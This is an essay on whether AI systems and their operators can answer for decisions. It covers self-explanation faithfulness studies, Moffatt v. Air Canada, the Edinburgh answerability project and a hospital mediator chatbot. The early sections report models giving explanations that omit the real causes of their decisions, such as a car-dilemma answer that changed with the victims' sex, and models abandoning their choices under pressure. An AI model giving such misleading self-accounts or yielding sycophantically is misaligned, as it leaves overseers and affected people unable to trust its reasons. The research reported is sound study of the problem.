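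Similar omissions could matter to people such as Nadia, the trainee doctor whose bank refused her a mortgage. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method for finding biases that significantly affect a model's decisions but are missing from its reasoning, and tests it on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Nadia could challenge the rule about moving house because the bank told her about it, but she could not have challenged a bias that the bank's reasons left out.

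The most encouraging evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model might assess a patient for heart disease and explain its verdict. Other models then predicted its verdict on a slightly different patient, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

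(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation added 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same verdict, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that models have a little information about themselves that outsiders lack.

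But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. The average score was lowest, at 6 per cent, for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

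Dialogue requires a program to respond to new information as well as predict accurately. If a bank's program rejects an applicant because her file has no proof of income, sending the proof should make a difference. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this with small open models. The models chose between candidates, such as films, and stated what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi then added the missing fact and asked again. In one of three designs, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile, but the other two designs did not confirm the result. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the profile already contained what the model had listed as missing.

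A fluent admission of error is not good evidence of improvement either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. After being told the correct matches, one model mentioned its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. Without information about where the answers came from, that model had also been the least accurate and most confident of the six. The study used only three exam answers, so it cannot establish how common this is. But parents who heard the robot dog admit that it had misjudged their son would still need to know whether anyone had changed how it ran.

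It is unclear whether larger models will solve these problems. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the leading companies' models, and Young found that how developers trained a model mattered more than its size.

### People make up reasons too

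Defenders of machine answers can point out that people are often wrong about their own reasons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recalls an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and they cited nonexistent differences between the pairs.

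Wu ran a similar test with 50 people, who chose the better of two AI-written responses and then justified their choice. On some trials, Wu secretly swapped in the response they had rejected. They missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This is confabulation, which *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) distinguishes from lying because people who confabulate believe what they say. A confabulated answer can therefore be sincere but false, although Kropf treats sincerity and truthfulness as parts of one requirement.

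*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* uses evidence that human decision-making is opaque to argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. This is a reasonable point about information. In some ways machines are easier to check than people, because an engineer can run the same decision a thousand times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a clinician who has misdiagnosed a patient.

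Peters (2022) replies in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that giving reasons affects what people do next. A manager who tells an applicant that she hires for experience will often try to live up to this, so her explanation can be a useful guide to her future decisions even if it was not why she chose the last person. Peters argues that AI explanation systems lack this feature, so people who are used to human reasons may rely too much on a machine's.

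For example, GPT-5.2's supposed principle about active measures did not hold for the next case. A company could partly fix this by storing the reasons its program gives and checking later decisions against them. But then the company would be responsible for keeping the program consistent with those reasons, and would be to blame if it stopped checking.

Being too willing to change would also be a problem. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two responses and then pressed them to abandon their choice. Among the 13 models with clean results, the median model gave way 91.4 per cent of the time. In the mortgage example, Owen withdrew the deduction because Nadia had shown that the bank's reason did not apply to her. A program that gave way to anyone who insisted would have approved her loan too, but it would also have approved applicants with much worse objections.

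Overall, the comparison with people weakens the case for machines that answer for themselves. The clinician who cannot explain her misdiagnosis must still answer to her patient, so her answerability does not depend on knowing her own mind accurately. It depends on her having taken charge of the patient's care, being able to put things right, and being exposed to the patient's response. Showing that a machine knows itself as well as she does would not show that it meets any of these conditions.

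### Air Canada's chatbot

A machine can give information without speaking for anyone, as a thermometer does. It can also speak for an organisation, so that people may treat its words as the organisation's own. The duty to answer for those words is separate, because whoever has it still owes something if the words are wrong. A Canadian dispute over the price of two flights involved all three.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to find a flight from Vancouver. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt read in a reply from the site's chatbot that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after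 travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for the reduction within a week.

Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon but would not pay the refund.

At the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt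 had reasonably relied on it. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

The chatbot gave Moffatt wrong information. For a customer's purposes it spoke for Air Canada, since Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the airline's website less than another. But only Air Canada owed Moffatt anything, and Moffatt's claim would have been the same if the airline had deleted the chatbot the next day.

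The decision is weak as a precedent. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. *Moffatt v Air Canada: A Misrepresentation by an AI Chatbot* (2024), a legal commentary, describes it as an incremental development from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so the case does not settle what happens when a learning system produces a statement nobody could have predicted. The ruling also depended on negligence, so Moffatt might have lost if the airline had tested the chatbot carefully and it had still made this mistake.

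Moffatt would have had a good claim to an answer even without a legal right to damages. The airline's representative had already given part of that answer by admitting the mistake and promising a correction. A more capable chatbot could have done the same within minutes, and if Air Canada had authorised it to issue refunds, it could also have paid Moffatt, though with Air Canada's money. If the chatbot had refused, Moffatt would have needed a person at the airline with the power to overrule it.

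## Whether answerability makes a system trustworthy

Air Canada admitted that its chatbot had misled Moffatt, and the tribunal made the airline pay. The next customer who asks the chatbot about fares still has to decide whether to believe it. That customer has better reason to believe it than Moffatt had if the airline corrected the chatbot after the complaint, but not if the airline only apologised and paid.

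Some researchers hope answerability can improve systems as well as help people after a mistake. Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues (2023), in *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems*, propose it as a way to make autonomous systems more trustworthy. Their University of Edinburgh project also asked clinicians, data scientists, policy advisers and members of the public which answers they would need.

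### From an answer to a reason for trust

Someone who says "this company answers for its robot dog, so the dog deserves trust" has left out several steps. A company's willingness to write to an injured child's parents implies nothing about how its dog runs. A fuller version of the argument is:

1. Someone answers for the system to the people it affects.
2. The answers show how competent the people behind the system are and what they value.
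3. Having to answer makes those people more careful.
4. They have the power and skill to change the system.
5. So the system probably deserves trust.

The claim about competence and values is about evidence. An honest answer helps people judge a system but doesn't improve it, and may show that they should not trust the system. Suppose the parents ask Martin, who runs product safety, for the age of the youngest child in the dog's tests, and he says she was seven. That is a good answer, and the parents can conclude from it that no toddler should play with the dog. But a practised spokesman can sound more competent than a shy engineer, so the parents would learn more from something they can check later, such as a promise to cap the dog's speed by June.

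Under agency cultivation, having to answer should make people more careful, though Vallor and Vierkant give no example involving autonomous systems. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues write that being answerable also means being open to change, and that organisations can learn from harmful decisions. An organisation will learn from them only if complaints reach someone with the authority and knowledge to act on them.

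The argument also depends on what counts as the system. Abeywickrama relates trustworthiness to a system's design, engineering and operation. An autonomous system includes its people, so the staff who handle complaints are part of it. If they are honest and helpful, that part of the system already deserves trust. But a system can deserve trust in one respect and not in another, and parents who ask whether they can trust the dog mainly want to know whether it will hurt their son again.

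### Two bus companies

Suppose two companies, one with red buses and one with blue, run driverless services in the same town. The red buses brake late on wet roads and hit somebody about once a month. The company that runs them telephones every injured person the same day, explains what happened, apologises and pays for treatment. The blue buses have hurt nobody in ten years, but their operator never replies to letters.

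Pedestrians should not trust the red buses. The simplest explanation is that the complaints staff cannot change the brakes. A defender of answerability could say that the company has not answered in full, because a wide answer can include a reform. But if a company counts as answering only once it has made its buses safe, answerable companies have safe buses by definition, and pedestrians learn nothing from the argument.

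Suppose the red company's engineers take the calls themselves. The calls upset them, and they work all winter on the brakes, but no sensor they can buy judges a wet road reliably. They admit this to callers. They are now answering about as well as anyone could, and the buses still hit people. They ought to stop running the buses in the rain. If they do, listening to injured people will have made the town safer, but only after several collisions, and thorough testing might have prevented the first one. Complaints are an especially poor way to learn about rare disasters, because the first complaint may come after many people have died.

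*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reports the computer scientist Michael Winikoff's three prerequisites for people to come to trust autonomous systems. There should be a social framework for recourse, and a system should be able to explain a decision that has bad consequences for its user. Developers should also verify and validate the system to give assurance that its most important behaviour is correct. The red company could meet the first two requirements and still run dangerous buses.

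*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* reaches a similar conclusion from a review of writing on AI in the public sector. Accountability is one of the most prominent conditions of trustworthiness in that literature, but no single principle or mechanism of accountability is enough. Those listed in the review include screening for bias, monitoring outcomes, a right to challenge decisions and an independent tribunal or ombudsman.

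The blue buses raise the opposite problem. Their passengers have good reason to expect to arrive unhurt, and ten years without an injury is better evidence of safety than any letter from the owner. Answerability therefore does not seem necessary for a bus to deserve trust as a safe way to travel.

One could object that the passengers only rely on the blue buses, as they rely on a bridge, and that trust involves more. Hatherall (2024) complains in *Regulation of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* that empirical studies of trust have often examined reliance and similar concepts instead. The difference matters when circumstances change. *Bringing Trust Building to Life Within Health Policy-Making* quotes a definition of trust as "a bet about the future contingent actions of others". Passengers can infer little from the safety record about whether the owner would cut maintenance if costs doubled,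 and they have no way to ask.

A safe bus can also harm someone. Suppose a blue bus detects smoke in a tunnel and rightly stops for three hours. Amir, a passenger, is on his way to see his dying father and arrives too late. Nobody tells him why the bus stopped or whether anyone tried to get the passengers out. If he cannot make sense of what happened, he suffers a hermeneutic harm, and *Hidden Risks* argues that AI makes such harms more likely even if the system is well designed and nobody misuses it. Amir might keep taking the bus to work, but he would be foolish to trust its owner to look after him if something went wrong again.

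Answerability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to deserve people's trust that it will work safely, though it can help. It probably helps most when a system is new or changes often, because the system then has no long safety record or an outdated one. But people also need to trust that somebody will put things right when a system fails, and a company that does not answer for what its system does cannot deserve that trust.

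### The project Making Systems Answer

The Edinburgh project, Making Systems Answer, was part of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. The programme's hub, run by the universities of Southampton and Nottingham and King's College London, coordinated six research nodes, according to the University of Southampton. The programme also funded separate work on responsibility, for which UKRI (2021) offered up to four grants from a total of £3 million and asked for teams that included the social sciences, arts and humanities.

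In November 2021, the University of Edinburgh announced that Shannon Vallor would lead one of these projects. It was to last 30 months from January 2022, with a grant of just over £559,000, according to the university's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines*. It ended on 31 October 2024, about four months later than planned. The team included Vierkant and the computer scientists Michael Rovatsos and Nadin Kökciyan. Nayha Sethi and Louise Hatherall carried out the socio-legal research on how people understand and experience regulation. The partners included the NHS AI Lab, the Scottish Government's Digital Directorate and the analytics company SAS, which all had a practical interest in whether people would trust autonomous systems.

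In the University of Edinburgh's later account of the project, Vallor describes three questions that the team kept bringing together. The moral and legal question was what answerability requires of the people who build, use and regulate AI. The social question was which answers people need to see AI systems as trustworthy. The technical question was how the design of AI could help organisations meet these requirements. This last question led the team to build a prototype mediator agent, a dialogue program that carries questions and remedies between an affected person and an organisation.

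Hatherall thinks earlier researchers have tended to treat trust as something that technical changes can adjust, assuming that making a system more transparent will inevitably make people trust it more. The team therefore wanted its own evidence on the social question. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues add that different people need different answers. A misdiagnosed patient will want to hear different things from someone wrongly refused a mortgage.

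Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues set out the fieldwork on a 2023 poster, *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*. It had four stages:

| Stage | Planned or completed size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping conversations | 12: four each in health, finance and government | To learn how organisations develop and use autonomous systems |
| Interviews | 13: five in health, three in finance and five in government | To find out what answers people wanted in different settings, and what they thought of regulation |
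| Focus groups | Four groups of eight: health, finance, government and the public | To discuss answerability through concrete examples |
| Workshops | Four: one for each strand of the work and one with other parts of the programme | To discuss which practices to build into design and regulation |

Keküllüoğlu and colleagues report that the team had completed the conversations, interviews and focus groups by September 2023. The Bayes Centre's *Making Systems Answer Project* (2023) had invited volunteers to join the three professional groups that May if they worked in the relevant sector and knew something about autonomous systems. Each group was to meet online for 90 minutes to discuss low- and high-stakes examples, and participants would receive a £25 voucher.

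### What people wanted to know

The poster presents its findings as tentative. People affected by autonomous systems wanted practical answers about how a system works, reasons for what it does, and what the team calls relational answers, about who else uses it. Relational answers mattered more in health. A patient might ask whether her doctor uses the system often, or whether other patients like her rely on it. People also sometimes wanted reassurance about their own ability to use one.

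Some relational answers are better evidence of trustworthiness than others. A doctor's confidence in a program should count for a lot if she has used it for three years and compared its results with her own, but for little if she uses it because everyone else in the hospital does. The patient would have to ask a further question to find out which is true, so a dialogue would help more than a leaflet stating that 80 per cent of doctors use the program.

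People would accept answers from a machine if little was at stake and the answers were concise and either accurate or clear about how accurate they could be. They also wanted to question the machine, particularly at first, to test its knowledge. This works less well on a language model than on a stranger, because the model can answer ten easy questions correctly and then give a false reason for its own decision.

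The team also reported evidence of responsibility gaps in healthcare, and thought these gaps made systems less trustworthy for both professionals and patients. Part of the difficulty was that regulation distinguishes a system's users from the people it affects, when the same person can be both. A doctor who follows a program's advice is its user, but she may also suffer if the advice is wrong and her patient blames her.

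Organisations recognised that they should provide answers, but their ideas about what people would ask came from experience without autonomous systems. The team thought these assumptions needed testing. For example, a bank that has spent decades explaining its loan officers' decisions may not expect customers to ask whether a person looked at their application.

Hatherall and Sethi published a fuller analysis of the four focus groups in January 2025, in *Exploring Expert and Public Perceptions of Answerability and Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. Their main conclusion is that answerability is beneficial in some contexts. They also found that people often need answers about what a system will do in future, and how an organisation's values are embedded in it, before they find it trustworthy.

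Both kinds of answer go beyond an explanation of a past decision. Nadia, the trainee doctor whose bank refused her a mortgage, could ask whether her next change of hospital would count against her. She could also ask why the pass mark is 60. A higher mark would protect the bank from more bad loans but turn away more people who would have repaid. The bank's choice of 60 reflects how it weighs its losses against applicants' interests, and she could not learn this from even a perfect account of how the program reached her score of 52.

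The finding about the future fits poorly with a theory of answerability that begins after somebody has been harmed. Many of the questions people wanted to ask would make sense before anything had gone wrong. The wide notion can accommodate some of them, since promises and reforms also concern the future. But a patient who asks how a hospital will use a new program next year is deciding whether to take a risk, not holding anyone responsible for a harm. If the hospital answers her and then breaks its word, she will have a complaint she would not otherwise have had.

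Hatherall and Sethi also found that members of the public and professionals differed over what counts as harm. This could undermine even a well-meant system of answers. In Matthias's example of a cancer program that errs towards false alarms, a hospital might count a missed cancer as a harm but regard two weeks of unnecessary fear as a normal part of screening. A patient who complained about the fear would then receive a polite reply but no remedy, and the hospital would record no problem to fix. Somebody outside the hospital may have to help decide what it must answer for.

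The study's discussions revealed a significant lack of clarity about what UK regulators expect, so participants could not easily look to them for guidance. That weakens the claim that having to answer makes people more careful, since a company that does not know what it must answer for may prepare for the wrong questions. In health, at least, the discussion was still under way in April 2026, when the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of UK health professionals, described a workshop to gather recommendations on how to guide and regulate professionals who use AI.

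### How far the fieldwork supports the argument

The conversations, interviews and focus groups involved at most 57 people. Studies of this size are good for finding questions that researchers had not thought of and for recording people's reasons. If one patient wants to know whether her doctor uses a program, that is useful for a designer to know, however many other patients share her concern.

Such a study cannot establish how common a view is, and it gives only weak support to comparisons. The finding that relational answers matter more in health is based on nine conversations and interviews in health and seven in finance, plus any evidence from the focus groups. The study planned only one group of eight members of the public, so their disagreement with professionals about harm might have looked different with another eight people. The poster lists only professional roles for the conversations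 and interviews, such as chief executive, clinician and developer, so some of the study's findings about affected people may reflect what professionals expect them to want.

The groups also discussed examples chosen by researchers who were interested in answerability. People who spend 90 minutes on that subject will talk about answers, and they might have cared more about testing or accuracy if the researchers had asked an open question. Someone who has recently lost a job or a relative because of a machine may want something that nobody thinks of in an online discussion.

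A more basic limit is that the team asked people what would lead them to find a system trustworthy, and people may be wrong about whether a system deserves their trust. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that trust also depends on context and changes over time. The Edinburgh fieldwork was not designed to test whether answerability makes systems better. To do that, researchers would have to follow organisations that adopt it and compare their later mistakes with those of similar organisations that do not.

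*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries that weighed accuracy against explanation. Jurors thought the more accurate system was fairer in the healthcare and recruitment examples. In criminal justice they preferred the more explainable system, and doubted whether AI should do such work without human involvement. They were comfortable with a harder-to-explain decision about kidney transplants, but still thought it was part of a doctor's job to tell the patient and answer any questions.

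The kidney example fits the Edinburgh finding that people accept a machine's answers mainly when little is at stake. It also supports separating explainability from answerability, since jurors would give up some explanation of the program but not a doctor who answers for its use. However, they asked who would be responsible for a wrong decision only when discussing the healthcare examples. Either people want someone to answer more in some settings than in others, or these jurors were thinking about other things when they discussed recruitment and crime.

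Other work also supports the finding about organisational values. In *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, focus group members cared about which organisation was behind a system and wanted human contact. One member trusted the NHS but not large corporations, though others thought private companies were better at innovation. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, in *Holding AI to Account*, argue that research on trustworthy AI focuses too much on one user and one machine, and so overlooks how an organisation's accountability affects people's trust. These views are understandable, but an organisation's reputation is a rough guide, because an NHS hospital may have bought its program from a company that its patients would distrust.

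Technical evidence would be a better guide if people could use it. *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, written by Thinks Insight & Strategy and published by the UK government, reports on people who each attended two focus groups, a week apart, about assurance, meaning checks that a system works as it should. They understood the general idea but did not always know how it applied to AI, and they found checks for safety and security easier to understand than checks for fairness. If people cannot easily judge a test report, they may go by how well someone answers their questions, and they would then trust the red bus company more than it deserves.

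*Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*, a design study with older adults and family carers, contrasts most clearly with the Edinburgh findings. The participants discussed trust and accountability mainly in terms of accuracy. One said they would stop using an assistant that gave a "totally crazy" response. People who can switch a device off may not need anybody to answer for it. But Nadia could not switch off her bank's program, and if other banks used similar ones, taking her application elsewhere might not have helped.

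## Building the means to answer: a mediator agent and the law

Nadia got her mortgage because she could talk to Owen, who worked at the bank and could change its decision. Someone who rings a large company about an automated decision may have to get past several people like Priya before finding anyone like Owen. The company may not even know which of its staff could explain what happened. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues designed their mediator agent for this situation, to let people ask for an explanation, a different decision or a remedy without staff having to answer every question by hand. European and British law already gives people a right to some of these things, mainly an explanation.

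### Explanation, action update and remedy

The mediator begins the dialogue by telling the person what it knows about her, asking whether this is correct, and giving the reasons for the decision. She can challenge any of the reasons, for example because it depends on outdated information. If the mediator has no reason to give, it can search the organisation's databases, or ask a member of staff or the developers who worked on the system. It finds these people through a list of roles and their holders that the organisation supplies.

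The second stage, the action update, starts when the person asks for a different decision. If she says the information was wrong, somebody can check it, and the organisation then changes the decision if it thinks it can. The dialogue then returns to the explanation stage, because the new decision may need explaining too. After Owen corrected the missed payment, for example, Nadia needed a second explanation before she could challenge the rule about moving house.

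Some decisions are not worth changing. If a bank failed to notice a fraud, flagging the payment a month later will not help the customer. An organisation may also think a change would cost too much. In both cases the dialogue goes straight to the remedy stage, which the person can also start herself once she has seen the explanation. A remedy might be money, a promise to change the algorithm so that it does not harm others in the same way, or several things together. The mediator can make an offer for her to accept or reject, or the two sides can negotiate. If she rejects the offer, the mediator brings in a person from the organisation, and she can ask for one at any stage.

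Keküllüoğlu and colleagues write that the affected person and the organisation's representatives decide together whether to change a decision, while the mediator only helps them talk. But the organisation can refuse a change on grounds of cost. The affected person has no comparable power, since turning down a remedy may leave her with nothing. The design includes no ombudsman or other outside body to settle the disagreement, so a bank could follow all three stages and still refuse every request.

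### Kathryn and her dogs

The main example is a real case from the United States. Kathryn has endometriosis, a condition that can be very painful, and was receiving opioids for it in hospital. A staff member then told her that she would get no more, without explaining why. She later discovered that her pets' opioid prescriptions were recorded under her name and had given her a high addiction risk score.

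Keküllüoğlu and colleagues take the case from a 2021 *Wired* article by the journalist Maia Szalavitz. Szalavitz evidently describes the same patient, without naming her, in a later piece that appears in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm involving AI. There Szalavitz is more cautious about the cause, saying that the patient's score "seems to have been elevated" by prescriptions for two rescue dogs. The prescriptions made it look as though the patient was going from doctor to doctor to obtain drugs. Szalavitz adds that the patient's gynaecologist then stopped treating her.

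The score came from NarxCare, a program made by Bamboo Health. According to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, its overdose risk score uses data from prescription-monitoring databases, including how many doctors have written prescriptions for a patient, how many pharmacies she has used and the doses. Two sick dogs could distort this score. If Kathryn had two doctors and each dog had its own vet, she would appear to have four prescribers.

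Bamboo Health did not share its formula with KFF Health News or address questions about the score's accuracy, but said it continues to review and validate the algorithm. *Dosing Discrimination*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reports that the company concedes using many other sources, including health records, court records and histories of sexual trauma. A patient who knew only about the prescriptions might therefore check them carefully and still miss the entry that raised her score.

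Keküllüoğlu and colleagues point out that it is hard to decide who should have answered Kathryn. The hospital used a product from another company, Bamboo Health, and the state, pharmacies and other healthcare providers supplied the data. The hospital could restart her medication but probably could not explain the score in detail. Bamboo Health could explain the score but was not treating her. A pharmacy might have been able to correct the record, but it had no reason to know that a hospital had acted on it.

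### Calculating who is responsible

One could try to work out mathematically which of them was responsible. Vahid Yazdanpanah and colleagues have developed methods for this, called formal responsibility reasoning. A researcher represents a system as a set of agents, lists what each can do, and specifies the outcome of every combination of actions. On one definition in this field, a group is responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented it and no smaller group within it could have.

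Suppose three things had to go wrong before Kathryn lost her medication: the pharmacy recorded the dogs' drugs under her name, Bamboo Health did not check for prescriptions written by vets, and the hospital did not ask her about the score. If each of them could have prevented the harm by acting differently, each is responsible on its own.

Suppose the hospital's rules forbid staff to override a score until Bamboo Health has corrected it, and Bamboo Health checks a record only when a hospital queries it. The pharmacy could still have prevented the harm alone, but the hospital and Bamboo Health could have done so only together, so they are responsible as a pair. A more demanding version of the definition also requires that the agents knew what to do. The hospital would usually meet this requirement because, even without knowing whose record was wrong, it could have adopted a policy of asking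 every patient with a high score.

This calculation could help a hospital decide who should share the cost of a remedy. But it gives Kathryn no way to explain that the drugs were for her dogs, which somebody would have to discover before building the right model. Even a correct result would give her a list of organisations, when she needed her medication and an explanation. The mediator's approach is simpler. The hospital that made the decision answers first and finds out the rest from others.

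### The chatbot

The prototype is a chatbot that the hospital runs. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues assume that someone has already confirmed that Kathryn is a patient there and that an automated system's decision led the hospital to stop her treatment. This leaves out much of the difficulty, since many people in her position would not know that a system was involved or which organisation to contact.

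The team built the chatbot with Rasa, an open-source library for conversational software. The developers list the user's possible intents, meaning what she might be trying to do with a message, and write example sentences for each. Rasa matches what she types to one of these intents and then carries out an action, which can be a fixed reply or involve looking something up. Rules determine some actions, such as answering a greeting with a greeting. Others follow what Rasa calls stories, which are sample sequences of moves in a conversation.

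The paper lists six of the intents for Kathryn's case:

| Intent | What Kathryn wants to do | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| `ask_treatment_stop` | Find out why her treatment stopped | Gives the reason |
| `why_at_risk` | Find out why she counts as at risk | Gives the reason for the rating |
| `ask_score_system` | Find out how the system calculated her score | Explains the score |
| `state_wrong_info` | Say that the information is wrong | Contacts a member of staff |
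| `accept_remedy` | Accept the hospital's offer | Processes her acceptance |
| `ask_human_assistance` | Talk to a person | Connects her to a representative |

In the example run, the chatbot greets Kathryn, suggests some questions and answers the ones she picks. When she says the prescriptions are wrong, the chatbot connects to a human representative. The hospital verifies the mistake and restarts her treatment. She then asks for a remedy and accepts what the hospital offers, though Keküllüoğlu and colleagues do not say what that is.

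In this scripted demonstration, the developers decided which questions the chatbot would recognise and how the conversation could go. The paper reports no patient or hospital using the chatbot. The demonstration shows that the three stages can fit together in a working program, but not whether someone in severe pain could use it or how long she would wait for the representative.

None of the six intents covers an objection like Nadia's, that the information is correct but the reason is bad. Suppose another patient really has seen six doctors, because it took that many to diagnose her endometriosis. She tells the chatbot that seeing six doctors is a sign of being ill and should not count against her. The chatbot might treat this as a claim that her record is wrong. A member of staff would then check the record, find it correct, and never reply to her objection.

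The developers could add an intent for this objection, but only if they thought of it first. A current language model could understand the objection without one, but it might invent a reason for the decision. A chatbot limited to an approved knowledge base can give only reasons that someone at the hospital has had a chance to check. It would be sensible to use a language model to recognise what a patient is objecting to and decide which member of staff should see the objection, but to keep it from composing the hospital's reasons.

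In the happy ending, Kathryn's treatment restarts, but the dogs' prescriptions stay in the databases, so her gynaecologist and the next pharmacy she visits may see the same score. Szalavitz describes another patient with a high score, to whom pharmacies repeatedly refused to supply addiction medication. A full answer to Kathryn would include getting the record corrected at its source and telling her when this had happened. The mediator would need to reach people in several organisations to do this, but the published design lists staff from only one.

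### From plan to follow-up

The original plan was broader than the prototype. The team proposed to develop a formal language for representing the meaning of questions and answers, and then a framework in which developers, users and regulators could work together to produce the answers people expect (University of Edinburgh, *Informatics researchers to help make autonomous systems more responsible*). The 2023 paper mentions an ontology, a formal description of the actors and their relationships, but the example run involves only one patient and one hospital. The team intended to simulate other kinds of user and harm next, and to hold workshops with companies and developers. The University of Edinburgh lists a handbook for practitioners, published in 2025.

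In a follow-up study, *Understanding user trust and expectations in answerable sociotechnical systems*, Keküllüoğlu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that offering explanations and remedies through a mediator did not affect how much people trusted the organisation. They also asked people what they expected from mediators and what benefits and risks they saw.

People may be right to respond this way, because a hospital does not become more trustworthy by installing a chatbot, though the result is disappointing for anyone who hoped that a mediator would win people's trust. Hatherall and colleagues listed the benefits on their 2023 poster as quicker responses, more consistent answers and easier identification of where a system fails. A mediator could provide all of these without changing anyone's trust.

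A better test would compare what happens to complaints with and without a mediator. A bank could send a random half of its disputed loan decisions to a mediator and the other half to its usual complaints department. Researchers could then count how many wrong decisions the bank reversed in each group, how long this took and how many customers gave up. Someone independent would need to judge which decisions were wrong, because otherwise the bank could look good by consistently rejecting everyone.

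### Whether a chatbot makes the distance greater

A mediator could widen the vulnerability gap instead of closing it, because a chatbot could very effectively shield the people who make decisions. Martin already leaves the parents' calls to Priya. With a mediator, the robot dog's manufacturer would not need Priya to take them either, and Martin could read a summary that no human had written.

The writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for arrangements in which nobody can be called to account for a decision. In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies argues that managers create some of them deliberately to protect themselves, while others result from making decisions on an industrial scale. Managers who want protection will set up the mediator to keep complaints away from them, but where the trouble is the number of decisions, the mediator could help managers find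 the complaints that need their attention.

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 questions a month about automated decisions, and staff need half an hour to answer each one, or 500 hours in total. If a chatbot can deal fully with 900 of them, staff could spend five hours on each of the other 100 in the same 500 hours, and talk to those patients properly. But the hospital could also keep to half an hour per question and cut the work to 50 hours. The chatbot would be identical in both cases, so its design alone cannot determine whether it brings patients closer to the staff.

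The 900 easy questions may not all be easy, either. Kathryn did not know at first that her record was wrong. If she had asked a chatbot for the reason, it might have told her that she had too many prescriptions, and she might have believed that the hospital disapproved of her treatment. A pharmacist reading the list aloud could have noticed a vet's name on it. A mediator should therefore show people both a reason and the information behind it, and should not count a question as settled just because the person stopped typing.

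In Kathryn's case, a member of staff was already talking to her. The hospital could have made sure this person knew why the treatment had stopped and whom to ring if Kathryn objected, which would have been quicker and kinder than a chatbot. Mediators look more useful for banks, insurers and government departments, whose customers rarely meet staff. Even there, mediators should make it easy to reach a person, because someone who has just learned that she lost her home because of a machine's mistake may not want to discuss compensation with another machine.

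She should at least know that the mediator is an AI agent. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required this disclosure since 2 August 2026. The requirement protects her from mistaking the mediator for a sympathetic employee, but it does not oblige the bank to provide an employee.

### A name, the power to act, a record and a deadline

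Kathryn's case suggests what a mediator would need to bring the two sides together, starting with a named person. A button marked "talk to a representative" could connect her to someone different each time, and she would have to explain about the dogs again. If the chatbot told her that her case was with Helen Marsh, the senior pharmacist on her ward, she would know whom to ask for. Helen would also know that Kathryn's pain was now her concern.

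Helen must have the authority to change the decision, or she would be like the airline desk agent. In a hospital, this means being able to restart the medication or get a doctor to do so the same day, even if Bamboo Health has not yet corrected the score. If a decision involves more money or risk than one employee can reasonably control, she should be able to take it to someone who can decide, but she should still be the one who reports back.

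Both of them need a record of what the system used, what it recommended and what staff did about it. Without one, Helen may be unable to tell whether the hospital stopped the opioids because of the score or because a doctor was worried about side effects. The record should also include the conversation with the mediator and the hospital's promises. If the hospital promises to have the databases corrected, Kathryn can hold it to that after she goes home. She should have a copy, because the record mostly protects the hospital if no one else can read it.

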